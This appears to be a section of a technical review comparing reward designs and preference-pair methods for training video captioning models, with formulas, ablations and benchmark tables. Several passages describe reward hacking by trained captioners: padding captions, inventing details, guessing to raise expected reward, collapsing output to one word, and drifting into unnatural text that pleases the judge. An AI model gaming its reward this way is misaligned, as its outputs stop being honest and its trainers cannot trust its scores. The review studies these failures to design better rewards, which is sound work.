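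Having a model do the checking would be much cheaper. In *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026) tested model checkers on 2,000 pairs of statements that differ in one detail. A checker has to accept the true statement and reject the false one. The best of four purpose-built detectors did both for 34.6 percent of pairs, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Two of the detectors, which measure general similarity between text and video, scored about 7 percent because they usually treated both statements alike. General-purpose models did far better, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring 83.6 percent and GPT-5 79.5 percent, but these models were weaker on actions and camera movement. GPT-5 scored only 35.7 percent on captions about camera movement.

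Those tests use single claims about clips that last around 50 seconds. Finding the errors in a full caption is much harder. When Kim and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the video and a caption, it found an average of 37 percent of the wrong sentences, or 40 percent when it also had the sound. Only about 55 percent of the sentences it flagged were wrong. A reward based on such a checker would miss about three in five false sentences, and nearly half of the sentences it penalized would be true.

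## Replacement rewards for captions and how well they work

A video model that checks a whole caption misses most of the false sentences, so its verdict on whether a description is true isn't enough for a reward. Six recent systems try to make judging easier. The simplest uses a single score from the judge. Others have a language model answer questions from the caption, and the most demanding ones have the judge check particular claims against the video.

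Two kinds of bad caption are useful for testing each reward design. One is padded with every detail anybody might ask about. The other includes an invented detail that the reward never checks, such as a dog in a kitchen that has none.

### One score for the whole caption

*UGC-VideoCaptioner* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3B model to describe short TikTok videos, including their sound. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the reference captions and graded the model's captions against them during GRPO training. Each caption received a whole-number score from 1 to 5 for how well it covered the setting, the people and objects, the sound, the on-screen text and the purpose of the video. A caption that clearly contradicted the reference could score at most 2.

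A second reward depends on length. It is 0 if the caption is less than half as long as the reference, 0.5 if it is 50 to 70 percent as long, and 1 if it is longer than that. This stops the model from writing too little, but there is no upper limit, so padding is penalized only if Gemini lowers the score for it. An invented detail, such as a dog that isn't in the video, will probably also go unpenalized if nothing in the reference contradicts it. Because Gemini also wrote the references, it is unlikely to catch its own mistakes in them, so a caption that repeats one may score higher than a caption that gets the fact right.

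GPT-4o graded the results on 1,000 videos. The average score was 52.2 before training, 59.0 after SFT on 1,000 captions, and 60.0 after reinforcement learning on 1,000 more. SFT on 10,000 captions gave 59.9. The two-stage training reached about the same score with a fifth of the data, but its second stage added only one point, and part of that could come from the extra 1,000 videos. Reinforcement learning without SFT reached 55.4.

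Wu and colleagues report no reward hacking, but Yang and colleagues observed it when they used whole-caption scores as rewards for image captioning. When the judge was UnifiedReward, a model trained to score images and text, captions shrank until the captioning model wrote only the word "description". Yang and colleagues attribute this to the short captions in the judge's training data. When the judge was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, captions instead grew into long passages only loosely connected to the image.

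On video, whole-caption scores have worked better. Three groups compared such a score with their own more detailed reward: Yang and colleagues for CapRL++, Gao and colleagues for CuRe, and Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AVCap*, for a captioner that also describes sound.

| System | Test | Before reinforcement learning | Whole-caption score | System's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapRL++ | Benchmark questions answered from the caption | 41.2 | 44.7 | 47.5 |
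| AVCap | AVCap-Score | 53.0 | 53.7 | 56.9 |
| CuRe | DREAM-1K, F1 | 34.7 | 37.4 | 41.4 |

The single score produced 17 to 56 percent of the gain from the detailed reward. The first two tests favour the detailed rewards because they measure captions in nearly the same way as those rewards do.

### Multiple-choice questions answered from the caption

CapRL++ treats a caption as good if someone who can't see the video can answer questions from it. The captioner describes the clip without knowing the questions. A language model then receives the caption and a multiple-choice question, such as what the cook adds after the onions, and picks an option. The program compares its choice with the stored answer. It draws eight questions per caption, with repeats if necessary, and shuffles the options each time. The total reward is

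$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + \alpha R_{\text{format}} + \beta R_{\text{len}}$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the share of the eight questions answered correctly, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Half of $R_{\text{format}}$ is the share of time spans in the caption that don't end before they start. The other half is for listing them in chronological order. A model could earn all of it with invented times, so pressure to get the times right has to come from questions about when things happen.

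Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 3 Flash generated the questions. A filter kept only those that a video-language model answered correctly with the video and incorrectly without it. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 100,000 image items and then on about 20,000 video items, mostly from clips shorter than 30 seconds.

Only a few questions per video are necessary. In a smaller experiment, one question per video raised the average on three benchmarks from 39.7 to 45.2 percent, and four questions raised it to 46.5 percent. This probably works because the captioner can't predict the question, so it has to describe the clip broadly.

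The same uncertainty encourages padding. Without a length term, captions kept growing during training, and more than 30 percent hit the length limit and were cut off. Yang and colleagues added $R_{\text{len}}$, which is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 3,072. Caption length then settled and accuracy stayed about the same, so much of the extra text had been useless even for answering questions. But 2,048 tokens is still around 1,500 words, which is long for a description of a 30-second clip.

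Invented details are a harder problem. If no question mentions a dog, an invented dog has no effect on $R_{\text{acc}}$. Even when a question covers a detail, the captioner can gain by guessing. If the question has four options and the caption leaves the detail out, the language model has to guess and is right about 25 percent of the time. If the caption states a detail that has probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is about $q$, so the captioner gains by stating any detail with more than a 25 percent chance of being right.

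The results fit this incentive. For objects in the CaReBench benchmark, recall rose from 29.9 to 54.8 percent, while precision fell from 80.3 to 70.6 percent. For actions, recall rose from 23.9 to 40.6 percent and precision fell from 81.5 to 70.5 percent. Yang and colleagues note that some of the unmatched details are true but missing from the references, and they acknowledge occasional hallucinations. On DREAM-1K, precision fell less, from 89.4 to 82.3 percent, but their scoring there was lenient towards visually plausible details missing from the original references, so a believable invention could count as correct.

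CapRL++ captions are more informative than those from the untrained model or Qwen3-VL-235B. A text-only model answering benchmark questions from the captions scored an average of 47.5 percent with CapRL++, 41.2 with the untrained model and 46.0 with Qwen3-VL-235B. That test closely resembles the reward, so Yang and colleagues also ran a more independent one. They trained another model, Molmo2-4B, on CapRL++ captions and compared it with the same model trained on GPT-4o's captions for the same videos. The version trained on CapRL++ captions scored an average of 2.0 points higher on five general benchmarks and 13.4 points higher on three temporal grounding benchmarks. CapRL++ captions include timestamps, which explains much of the temporal grounding gain.

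### Open questions and graded answers

AVCap replaces the multiple-choice questions with open ones. A language model writes 20 questions per video from a reference caption, covering what can be seen, what can be heard and how the two fit together. During training, a judge answers each question from the model's caption alone, then gives that answer a score $s_k$ from 0 to 5 for its similarity to the stored answer. The reward is

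$$r = \frac{1}{20 \times 5} \sum_{k=1}^{20} s_k$$

Wu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-Omni-30B by SFT on 60,000 videos, then ran 200 steps of GRPO with this reward.

The formula has no length term, so the main limit on padding is a cap of 1,024 tokens per caption. In a manual check, 2 of 100 captions were overly verbose. Guessing at a detail is even safer than under CapRL++, because an open question can't be answered by luck when the caption omits the detail. An omission and a wrong guess will both usually score 0, so the model loses nothing by guessing. As before, an invented detail that no question covers doesn't affect the reward.

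AVCap's results show the same gap. On a test that counts missed and invented events separately, GRPO lowered the rate of missed events from 23.9 to 22.4 percent but barely changed the rate of invented events, from 10.4 to 10.3 percent. The whole-caption score lowered the rate of missed events to 22.9 percent but raised the rate of invented events to 11.6 percent.

The same experiment included BLEU, a word-overlap score, as a reward. It raised AVCap-Score from 53.0 to 54.3, slightly more than the whole-caption score did, but lowered the average on the TikTok benchmark from 83.5 to 82.8. The open questions raised that average to 85.1.

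### Adding a penalty for contradictions

MVRCap, the system in *Towards Comprehensive Video Captioning via Hierarchical Multi-Dimensional Verifiable Rewards*, combines a coverage reward based on open questions with a separate reward for accuracy. It uses 205,000 questions about 5,000 videos, covering six areas that include actions, timing and camera work. The coverage reward averages the share of correct answers across these areas so that no single one dominates.

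For the accuracy reward, the judge compares the caption with a reference caption and lowers the score for invented objects, wrong actions and events in the wrong order. If the cook in the reference fries the onion and then adds garlic, a caption that reverses the order scores lower. The judge may still miss an invented object, such as a dog, because it checks for contradictions with the reference and doesn't see the video.

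The third part is a length penalty. For a caption of $n$ tokens, it is

$$R_{\text{len}} = \max\left(-1,\; \min\left(0,\; \frac{1024 - n}{256}\right)\right)$$

A caption of 1,152 tokens, 128 over the limit, loses 0.5. Because the three parts of the reward have equal weight, this lowers the reward as much as missing half the questions. The penalty is much stricter than in CapRL++, but it still doesn't penalize padding up to 1,024 tokens.

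In the ablations, which start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SFT on 4,000 captions gave 45.2 percent accuracy on VDC, a benchmark for detailed captions. Reinforcement learning with the full reward then raised this to 49.7 percent. Leaving out the coverage reward gave 47.1 percent, leaving out the accuracy reward 47.9, and leaving out the length penalty 48.7. Every part of the reward improved accuracy, even the length penalty. Reinforcement learning without the SFT stage reached 44.3 percent, barely above the base model's 43.5.

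### Checking single claims against the video

CuRe is the first of these designs in which the judge examines the video. The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, splits the model's caption into individual claims and checks each one against up to 128 frames. It then matches the supported claims to a list of claims from a reference caption written by Gemini 3.0 Pro. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B with SFT on 78,144 captions and GRPO on 8,000 videos.

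Suppose a caption makes $C$ claims. The video supports $S$ of them, and $M$ of those also match one of the $R$ reference claims. True details that aren't in the reference get half credit:

$$p = \frac{M + 0.5\,(S-M)}{C}, \qquad r = \frac{M + 0.5\,u}{R + 0.5\,u}, \qquad u = \min(S-M,\; R-M)$$

Here $p$ is an adjusted precision, $r$ an adjusted recall, and $u$ limits how many extra details can count towards recall. The reward is $0.7p + 0.3r$, minus a penalty that starts when the caption has 1.5 times as many claims as the reference and reaches its maximum of 0.2 at 2.5 times as many. CuRe computes $p$ and $r$ separately for ten categories of claims and gives actions the most weight.

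The limit $u$ is meant to prevent reward hacking. Without it, the captioner raised its recall by adding correct but redundant details that the reference didn't mention.

The cooking caption with eight claims shows how the formula works. Five claims match facts in the six-fact reference, the claims about the red apron and the window are true but missing from the reference, and the claim about the cream is false. The table treats all claims as one category and assumes the judge makes no mistakes.

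| Caption | $p$ | $r$ | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight claims | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Without the cream | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Without the apron and the window | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| All eight plus ten more true, unlisted details | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Padding clearly lowers the reward. Without the limit, $r$ in the last row would have risen to 0.92. Unlike the plain F1 score, CuRe rewards deleting the false claim more than deleting the two true details. But deleting the true details still raises the reward a little, which encourages the model to stay close to what Gemini would have listed.

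A caption that includes an invented dog is now penalized even if the reference doesn't mention dogs, because $p$ falls whenever the judge rejects the claim. This protection depends on the judge's accuracy, which may be poor for some claims, such as those about camera movement.

On DREAM-1K, precision rose from 31.4 percent after SFT to 48.2 percent, while recall fell from 38.8 to 36.3 percent, the opposite of what happened with CapRL++. A reward based on plain claim-level precision and recall, without the half credit and the limit, gave an F1 of 38.8 percent, compared with 41.4 for the full reward. Gao and colleagues also used CuRe to rewrite the captions in three training sets for another model, and each rewritten set raised that model's average benchmark score by about 2 points.

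VCapsBench checks directly for invented details by using the caption to answer questions that people have verified. After SFT, the captions addressed 77.5 percent of the questions, 64.5 percent correctly and 13.0 percent wrongly. After training with CuRe, wrong answers fell to 10.8 percent without the captions leaving more out, as they addressed 78.6 percent of the questions.

Checking the captions takes a lot of compute. GRPO training took about 2,000 GPU hours for 125 steps and required calls to a 235B model for every caption. Gao and colleagues say the amount of compute limited them to single training runs, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

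### A witness and an adjudicator

*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge less to check. The judge compares the model's caption with a reference caption that mentions some of the facts in a picture or video. It looks for facts that the model's caption leaves out and for conflicts between the two texts, then checks only those points against the picture or video. The model's caption loses nothing if the reference turns out to be wrong. The judge then gives scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores. For video, the method adds a second reward for a randomly chosen segment, because a judge can miss small events in a long clip.

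The method's mathematical argument assumes that a video contains $N$ facts and that the reference states a random $m$ of them. The caption states $c$ facts correctly and $e$ incorrectly. The judge catches an error only if the reference also covers that fact. The chance that the caption covers every reference fact, and the chance that no error is caught, are

$$P_{\text{complete}} = \binom{c}{m} \Big/ \binom{N}{m}, \qquad P_{\text{uncaught}} = \binom{N-m}{e} \Big/ \binom{N}{e}$$

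where $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ items from $a$. With 20 facts and a reference that states six, a single error escapes with probability 14/20, or 70 percent. Two errors both escape 48 percent of the time. If the reference states 12 facts, these figures fall to 40 and 15 percent.

The first probability always rises as the caption states more facts correctly, and the second always falls as the caption makes more errors. The best caption is therefore complete and free of errors, and a short reference weakens the signal without changing this. Lu and colleagues conclude that a weak captioner's references can train a stronger captioner.

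This result depends on references omitting facts at random. If they usually leave out the background, invented background details go undetected nearly every time, and more training won't correct them. The probability model also doesn't fit an invented dog well, because the dog isn't a wrong version of one of the video's 20 facts, and a reference that never mentions dogs may not contradict it. The probabilities also describe an idealized judge, while the actual reward consists of scores that a model assigns.

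The evidence partly supports the argument. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with references from an existing captioner, used the trained model to write new references, and trained the original model again with those. Average accuracy on VDC rose from 30.8 percent to 35.2 percent after the first round and 36.0 percent after the second. On VCapsBench, the final captions answered 83.6 percent of the questions, up from 71.7, and answered 72.2 percent of all questions correctly, up from 63.3. About a quarter of the additional answers were therefore wrong, compared with 12 percent of the original model's answers.

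Padding also seems to be a problem. In a human evaluation on 500 images, VCap's captions averaged 1,511 words, while those of four leading models averaged 351 to 497. People confirmed 4,137 omissions in VCap's captions and 4,289 in Seed 2.0 Pro's, which were a third as long. VCap still had the best average rank. The text-quality score is meant to encourage conciseness, but its weight is only 0.01. It also penalizes statements such as "all elements have been described", which a model could otherwise use to make its captions seem more complete.

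In the ablations, which also used images, letting the judge see the image helped surprisingly little. The average on the CapMAS benchmark rose from 77.9 before training to 81.5 with the full reward, and it still reached 81.0 when the judge had the reference but not the image. When the judge had the image but no reference, training brought no gain, and the average was 77.7. On a second benchmark, removing the image lowered the score by 1.7 points and removing the reference lowered it by 3.8. Most of the signal therefore came from comparing the caption with the reference text. The reward matched people's preferences between two captions only 61.1 percent of the time, counting ties as agreement.

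### Comparisons with DPO-trained captioners

None of the six papers trains a DPO version of its own model on the same data, but several include existing captioners trained with DPO, mainly Tarsier2 and video-SALMONN 2.

Yang and colleagues report that a text-only model answering questions from Tarsier2-7B's captions averaged 37.8 percent, below even the 41.2 percent for their untrained 4B model. Tarsier2 is much closer to CuRe on DREAM-1K, a benchmark from the group that developed Tarsier, with an F1 of 40.1 percent compared with CuRe's 41.4, although CuRe is built on a newer and larger model. Tarsier2 has higher recall but lower precision than CuRe.

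On video-SALMONN 2's own test, the model's combined rate of missed and invented events was 38.8 percent, compared with 35.9 percent for the 7B version of AVCap. But AVCap had already reached 36.8 percent after SFT, before it was trained with its question-based reward. Differences in data and base models could account for all of these results, so the results don't establish whether DPO or GRPO is better for captioning.

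### Whether the rewards are verifiable

In both Yang and colleagues' system and MVRCap, the score depends on how a language model processes the caption, although Yang and colleagues call their reward verifiable and MVRCap has the word in its title.

| System | Decided by a fixed rule | Decided by a model | Judge sees the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGC-VideoCaptioner | Length | Overall score | No |
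| CapRL++ | Whether the chosen option is right, time format, length | Which option the caption supports | No |
| AVCap | Average of the grades | Answers and their grades | No |
| MVRCap | Length | Whether the caption answers each question, contradictions | No |
| CuRe | Precision and recall from counts, length | Claims, support and matches | Yes |
| VCap | Weighted sum | Omissions, conflicts and scores | Yes |

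The case for calling a reward "checkable" is strongest for CapRL++. Its language model reads the caption and chooses an option, and a program compares that choice with a stored answer. Because the model doesn't rate the caption, flattery or a style the model favors should gain little. Language models also read short texts reliably. When Wu and colleagues checked 100 question-and-answer pairs for AVCap by hand, they found an error rate of 1 percent.

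The program checks the answer a language model gives after reading the caption, not the caption itself, so a different reader could lead to a different reward for the same caption. When CapRL++ drew only one question per caption, average accuracy was 43.9 percent, compared with 45.7 percent with eight. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the reader's preference for certain option positions. The stored answers also come from models. Even with a perfect reader, the reward would show only that a caption is useful for the chosen questions. Lu and colleagues similarly object that such rewards are limited by their pool of questions.

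The word "verifiable" fits the other systems less well. In AVCap and MVRCap, a model also decides whether an answer matches the stored one, and MVRCap's accuracy score is a model's graded judgment of a text. If "verifiable" means that a fixed rule does the whole check, only small parts of these rewards qualify, such as the length terms and the time format. CuRe and VCap come closest to verifying a caption in the everyday sense because their judges examine the video, but they also rely most on a model's judgment.

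## Preference pairs for description, and pipelines that use both signals

Training with a caption reward requires a score for every caption the model samples, and a judge model supplies most or all of that score. With preference pairs, the judge only has to pick the better of two captions, and developers can discard pairs that are too similar in quality to rank confidently. Some methods need no judge because they create the worse example by altering the video.

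### One answer with two videos

In most preference pairs the video stays the same and the answers differ, so a model can lower the loss just by learning which style of writing the judge prefers. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PaMi-VDPO*, do the reverse. They keep one answer and pair it with two videos, the original and an altered copy that should support the answer less well. In the basic form, VDPO, the loss is

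$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VDPO}} = -\log \sigma \left( \beta\, h(y \mid x, v_w) - \beta\, h(y \mid x, v_l) \right)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ a stored answer from SFT data, $v_w$ the original video and $v_l$ the altered one. As in DPO, $h$ measures how much more likely training has made the answer. Training makes the answer more likely with the original video than with the altered one. Since the text is identical on both sides, its length and phrasing can't give the preference away.

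When the two sides of a preference pair use different videos, part of the theory behind DPO no longer applies. The video is part of the prompt $x$, so the term $Z(x)$ from DPO's derivation differs between the two sides and doesn't cancel. The loss is then a practical way to contrast two videos rather than a fitted model of anyone's preferences.

The main difficulty is choosing the alteration. Ding and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on about 10,000 items, trying one kind of alteration at a time. The model learned little from clips of unrelated videos because they were too easy to tell apart. Using another clip from the same video raised scores on hallucination tests by 3.5 points but lowered scores on general tests by 1.1.

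They attribute the loss to false rejections. If the question is what colour the cook's apron is, a reversed clip supports the answer as well as the original does, yet training still makes that answer less likely when the model is given the reversed clip. To test this, they shuffled the frames for two sets of 3,000 questions. They used GPT-4o to select time-dependent questions for one set and sampled the other at random. Training on the time-dependent set reduced hallucinations without hurting general performance, while training on the random set was unstable and hurt general performance.

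The full method, PaMi-VDPO, uses two altered clips per item, usually another clip from the same video and a shuffled version. It measures how much each alteration changes the model's output for that question and gives the clip with the larger change more weight:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{d_i}}{\sum_j e^{d_j}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, computed between the model's outputs for the original clip and for altered clip $i$. In the loss, the weighted sum of the two altered clips' $h$ values replaces the term for the single altered clip. For the apron question, shuffling hardly changes the output, so the shuffled clip gets the smaller weight.

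The weights can't differ by much, however. The divergence between two distributions is at most 0.69, so if the method averages it over tokens, the most uneven weights for two clips are two-thirds and one-third, and a false rejection still gets at least a third of the weight. This fits the ablation, in which equal weights achieved most of the improvement on hallucination tests (4.6 points, against 5.3 for the full method). The weighting mattered more on general tests, where the gain was 1.2 points with it and 0.4 without.

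The table compares the results, in percent, of training methods on the same 10,000 items. For the DPO row, GPT-4o labelled answers that the model had generated from differently altered videos.

| Training | VideoHallucer | EventHallusion, yes-or-no questions | EventHallusion, descriptions | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5 | 61.3 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| SFT | 50.1 | 66.0 | 30.7 | 68.0 |
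| DPO | 51.2 | 69.9 | 31.7 | 67.6 |
| VDPO | 51.1 | 67.2 | 32.7 | 65.9 |
| PaMi-VDPO | 53.8 | 67.9 | 38.5 | 68.2 |

The description column is the most relevant to captioning. In that test, a language model answers questions using only the video model's description. PaMi-VDPO raised the score by 5.3 points, and the other three methods lowered it slightly. DPO scored highest on the benchmark's yes-or-no questions, so getting better at rejecting false claims did not make its descriptions more accurate. On a second model, LongVA, DPO did raise the description score, from 22.2 to 25.9 percent, but PaMi-VDPO raised it to 34.8 percent.

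Some of the improvement on VideoHallucer may come from answering "no" more often. VDPO gained 7.1 points on questions about things that aren't in the video but lost 8.6 on questions about things that are. PaMi-VDPO gained 9.1 and lost only 1.3, so most of its improvement must have another cause.

### Tarsier2 and descriptions of damaged videos

In *Tarsier2*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured omissions as well as invented details, before and after DPO. Their 7B captioner, from ByteDance, describes the original video to produce the preferred answer and a damaged copy to produce the rejected one. They swap two quarters of the video or reverse a long stretch of it to provoke errors in the order of events. They keep only half the video's duration or drop half the frames to provoke omissions.

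Damaging a video doesn't always make its description worse, since dropping frames from a nearly still video changes little. Yuan and colleagues therefore filter the pairs with AutoDQ, an automatic method that compares the events in a description with those in a reference. The preferred description must be at least as good on both recall and precision, and its leads on the two must add up to at least 0.3. For example, a pair passes if recall is 0.55 against 0.35 and precision is 0.60 against 0.45, because the leads of 0.20 and 0.15 add up to 0.35.

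They trained on 20,000 pairs. The table gives DREAM-1K results in percent, including results for two versions that each leave out one part of the method.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 42.5 | 39.3 | 40.8 |
| DPO, both descriptions from the original video, filtered | 44.5 | 39.0 | 41.5 |
| DPO, damaged videos, no filter | 39.9 | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| DPO, damaged videos, filtered | 42.8 | 41.1 | 42.0 |

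The full method mainly reduced omissions, raising recall by 1.8 points and precision by only 0.3. The other rows suggest that how developers build the pairs determines which type of error decreases. Pairing two descriptions of the same video improved precision but not recall. Pairs made with damaged videos improved recall, probably because the rejected descriptions often lacked events, but without the filter they lowered precision by 2.6 points. These differences are small, and the scores have no error bars. AutoDQ and DREAM-1K also come from the same earlier project, so the benchmark probably favours the same qualities the filter selects for.

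A separate test, EventHallusion, gives some support. Its description score rose from 59.4 to 63.3 percent after DPO, while its yes-or-no score barely changed, from 84.4 to 84.6 percent. Accuracy on ordinary video questions also stayed about the same.

Human comparisons cover only the finished model, so they can't isolate the effect of DPO. On 250 videos, annotators preferred Tarsier2 to GPT-4o by 8.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5 points, and called 40 percent of the comparisons ties. *Tarsier* (2024), the paper on the earlier model, reports a 4.8-point lead for Tarsier2 in a similar comparison. Both results are compatible with a small lead or none.

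### video-SALMONN 2 and repeated rounds of pairs

*video-SALMONN 2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the video intact and uses a text model to choose between two captions. GPT-4o first splits a reference caption into single events. The captioner, which also processes sound, writes two captions, and GPT-3.5 compares each with the list, counting the events that the caption misses, describes wrongly or adds. The missing rate is the number of missed events divided by the number of listed events. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong and added events divided by the same number. The caption with the lower sum of the two rates is preferred.

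If a reference lists 30 events, a caption that misses six, gets two wrong and adds one has a missing rate of 20 percent, a hallucination rate of 10 percent and a total of 30 percent. GPT-3.5 doesn't receive the video, so it counts a true event that the reference omits as a hallucination. As with AVCap's reward, a wrong guess about a listed event carries no greater penalty than leaving it out.

Tang and colleagues drop pairs with a small gap in total error, which removes many of the judge's doubtful choices. The minimum gap is 5 percentage points in the first round of training and 20 to 23 in later rounds. In the first round, using Qwen3-4B as the judge led to the same total error as using GPT-3.5, a much larger model.

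Training consists of six rounds of DPO. Before each round, the current model generates new preference pairs and becomes the new reference model. The loss includes a small SFT term on the reference captions. Plain DPO did slightly better in the first round, with a total error of 32.3 percent against 33.7 percent, but the version with the SFT term did clearly better from the second round on.

The finished model missed 10.0 percent of events and had a hallucination rate of 12.9 percent, compared with 23.3 and 27.4 percent for the starting model. The improvement cannot all be attributed to DPO, because the starting model had no audio input and had not been through the group's SFT stage. About 18 percent of the events in the test references are speech or other sounds, so adding audio could explain much of the drop in missed events.

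The figures after the first round are a better baseline, since the model already had audio input by then. Between then and the end of training, omissions fell from 13.8 to 10.0 percent and inventions from 19.9 to 12.9 percent. Repeated preference training seems to have reduced both kinds of error, especially inventions, though the SFT term may have contributed, and the last round also included question-answering data. The absolute error rates on this test are less certain. Wu and colleagues, who built AVCap, reported a total error rate of 38.8 percent for video-SALMONN 2, while the model's own paper reported 22.9 percent.

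An earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing Multimodal LLM for Detailed and Accurate Video Captioning* (2024), compares the finished model with its SFT version, which already processed audio. Omissions fell from 26.7 to 6.9 percent and inventions from 26.9 to 6.8 percent. However, the SFT version had a repetition rate of 36 percent, so some of the improvement may come from reducing repetition.

The same paper documents a side effect. No captions had unnatural language after the first two rounds, but 12 percent did after the seventh, and benchmark scores sometimes stayed high even when the language was unnatural. The model had apparently learned to write text that scored well with the judge but that people wouldn't want to read. To fix this, the researchers stopped after six rounds, had the model caption many videos, and discarded the unnatural captions. They then trained the pre-SFT model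 on the remaining 180,000 captions and ran one more round of DPO. The 2025 version has no such step and ends with a higher total error, 22.9 percent against 13.7, though it also starts from a different base model.

As with Tarsier2, better captions did not lead to better answers to ordinary questions. Accuracy fell slightly on NExT-QA and MLVU but rose on Video-MME, where sound can help.

### What a published recipe can show

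Reports on whole training pipelines show which signals developers chose for which tasks. They can show that a choice caused the result only if the developers also trained a version without it and kept everything else the same. For example, Alibaba switched the last training stage from DPO to reinforcement learning between Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, but it also changed much else, so the newer model's better scores don't measure how much the switch contributed.

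The survey by Tang and colleagues names three video models trained with variants of DPO and eight trained with GRPO, with Fact-R1 on both lists. It also cites more than 20 further works for GRPO. These counts show that GRPO is popular for video reasoning, but they don't measure whether it works better than DPO.

The table lists the choices in five systems.

| System | Use of preference pairs | Use of checkable rewards | Last stage |
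|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsier2 | 20,000 pairs of descriptions | None | DPO |
| video-SALMONN 2 | New pairs of captions in each of six rounds | None | DPO with an SFT term |
| ARC-Hunyuan-Video | Tried in a pilot, then dropped | 100,000 multiple-choice and 35,000 grounding items | SFT |
| Fact-R1 | 5,000 pairs with human labels | Real-or-fake labels, plus smaller rewards | GRPO |
| VerIPO | DPO in a loop with GRPO | GRPO in a loop with DPO | Repeats the loop |

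### ARC-Hunyuan-Video: checkable tasks before summaries

*ARC-Hunyuan-Video-7B* (Ge, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a Tencent model for short videos like those on TikTok. The model has to summarize them, including the creator's intention, and no fixed rule can check that. The group ran a pilot to find the best way to use a small set of human-written summaries. A language model scored the results from 1 to 10 by comparing them with human summaries of 140 videos.

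| Training in the pilot | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 6.42 |
| DPO, human summaries preferred to the model's own | 6.50 |
| SFT on the human summaries | 6.67 |
| GRPO on checkable tasks, then SFT on the human summaries | 6.99 |

The checkable tasks were temporal grounding and multiple-choice questions about fine detail, timing, the order of events and the reasons for them, and the creator's intention. Ge and colleagues argue that these tasks prepare the model to learn from the human summaries by giving it a fuller understanding of the video and a better sense of time.

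The pilot gives this explanation some support. Training with GRPO before SFT scored 0.32 points higher than SFT alone. But GRPO also added new questions and more training, and the pilot included no run that used SFT on those same questions, so the extra data could explain the gain as well as the reward could. The paper also doesn't report the spread of the scores. If the difference between two models' scores on one video had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error over 140 videos would be 0.17, and the gain would be just under two standard errors.

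DPO probably did poorly because its preferred answers were human summaries. Ge and colleagues suspect a mismatch between these summaries and what the model would write itself, and two other groups found that reference answers make poor preferred answers because a model can distinguish them by their style. The pilot therefore tested only one unpromising way to build pairs. It didn't test pairs of the model's own summaries, as in video-SALMONN 2, or DPO after GRPO.

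The full pipeline follows the order that worked best in the pilot. After two stages of SFT, the second on 146,000 items with reasoning traces, the model trains with GRPO on 100,000 multiple-choice questions and 35,000 grounding items. The reward is 1 or 0 for a multiple-choice answer and the IoU for a time span. A final SFT stage, meant for subjective tasks, uses 25,000 human-annotated items for open questions, summaries and chapter captions. Most of the data in this stage still comes from checkable tasks, with 150,000 multiple-choice and grounding items that include reasoning the model generated itself. These items were kept only if the answer passed a check.

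Ge and colleagues report that the finished model improved engagement and satisfaction among users of a real product. This is useful evidence about the whole model, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from GRPO rather than from the millions of training videos and the added audio encoder.

### Pipelines that run both DPO and GRPO

VerIPO, from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), repeats a loop of GRPO, then a verifier, then DPO. In their view, GRPO alone relies on noisy or expensive training data and improves long reasoning traces and accuracy only inconsistently. New pairs in each round can keep DPO from training on outdated answers, and a verifier that examines the reasoning can distinguish between two answers that earn the same reward for a correct letter. That distinction depends on how well the verifier judges reasoning, so this part of the training signal is no longer a fixed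 check.

Fact-R1, the misinformation detector, runs DPO only once, before GRPO. Zhang and colleagues use human-labelled pairs to correct faults that a real-or-fake label can't identify, such as reasoning that blames the wrong person or place for the falsehood. GRPO then trains mainly on the label. For a fake video, the reward is

$$R = 0.7\, R_{\text{label}} + 0.1\, R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\, R_{\text{words}} + 0.1\, R_{\text{entity}}$$

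$R_{\text{words}}$ rewards expressions such as "First" and "However", which a model can add without reasoning any better. For $R_{\text{entity}}$, a judge model checks whether the reasoning names the falsified detail. Two extra tasks, reading text in news images and captioning news videos, have their own rewards, and captions are scored with ROUGE, which measures word overlap. This "verifiable" stage therefore relies partly on a model's judgment and on word overlap.

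The ablations leave each part's contribution in doubt. On the group's own test set of 2,000 videos, the full system reached 81.2 percent accuracy. Skipping GRPO gave 79.8 percent, but running GRPO without the captioning task gave only 75.5. Taken at face value, these scores mean that GRPO lowered accuracy unless the model also trained on captioning, but large variation between runs could produce the same pattern. The rows for training without SFT and training without audio are also identical in all four scores, which suggests a copying error. The ablations remove stages but never reorder them, so they provide no evidence that DPO belongs before GRPO.
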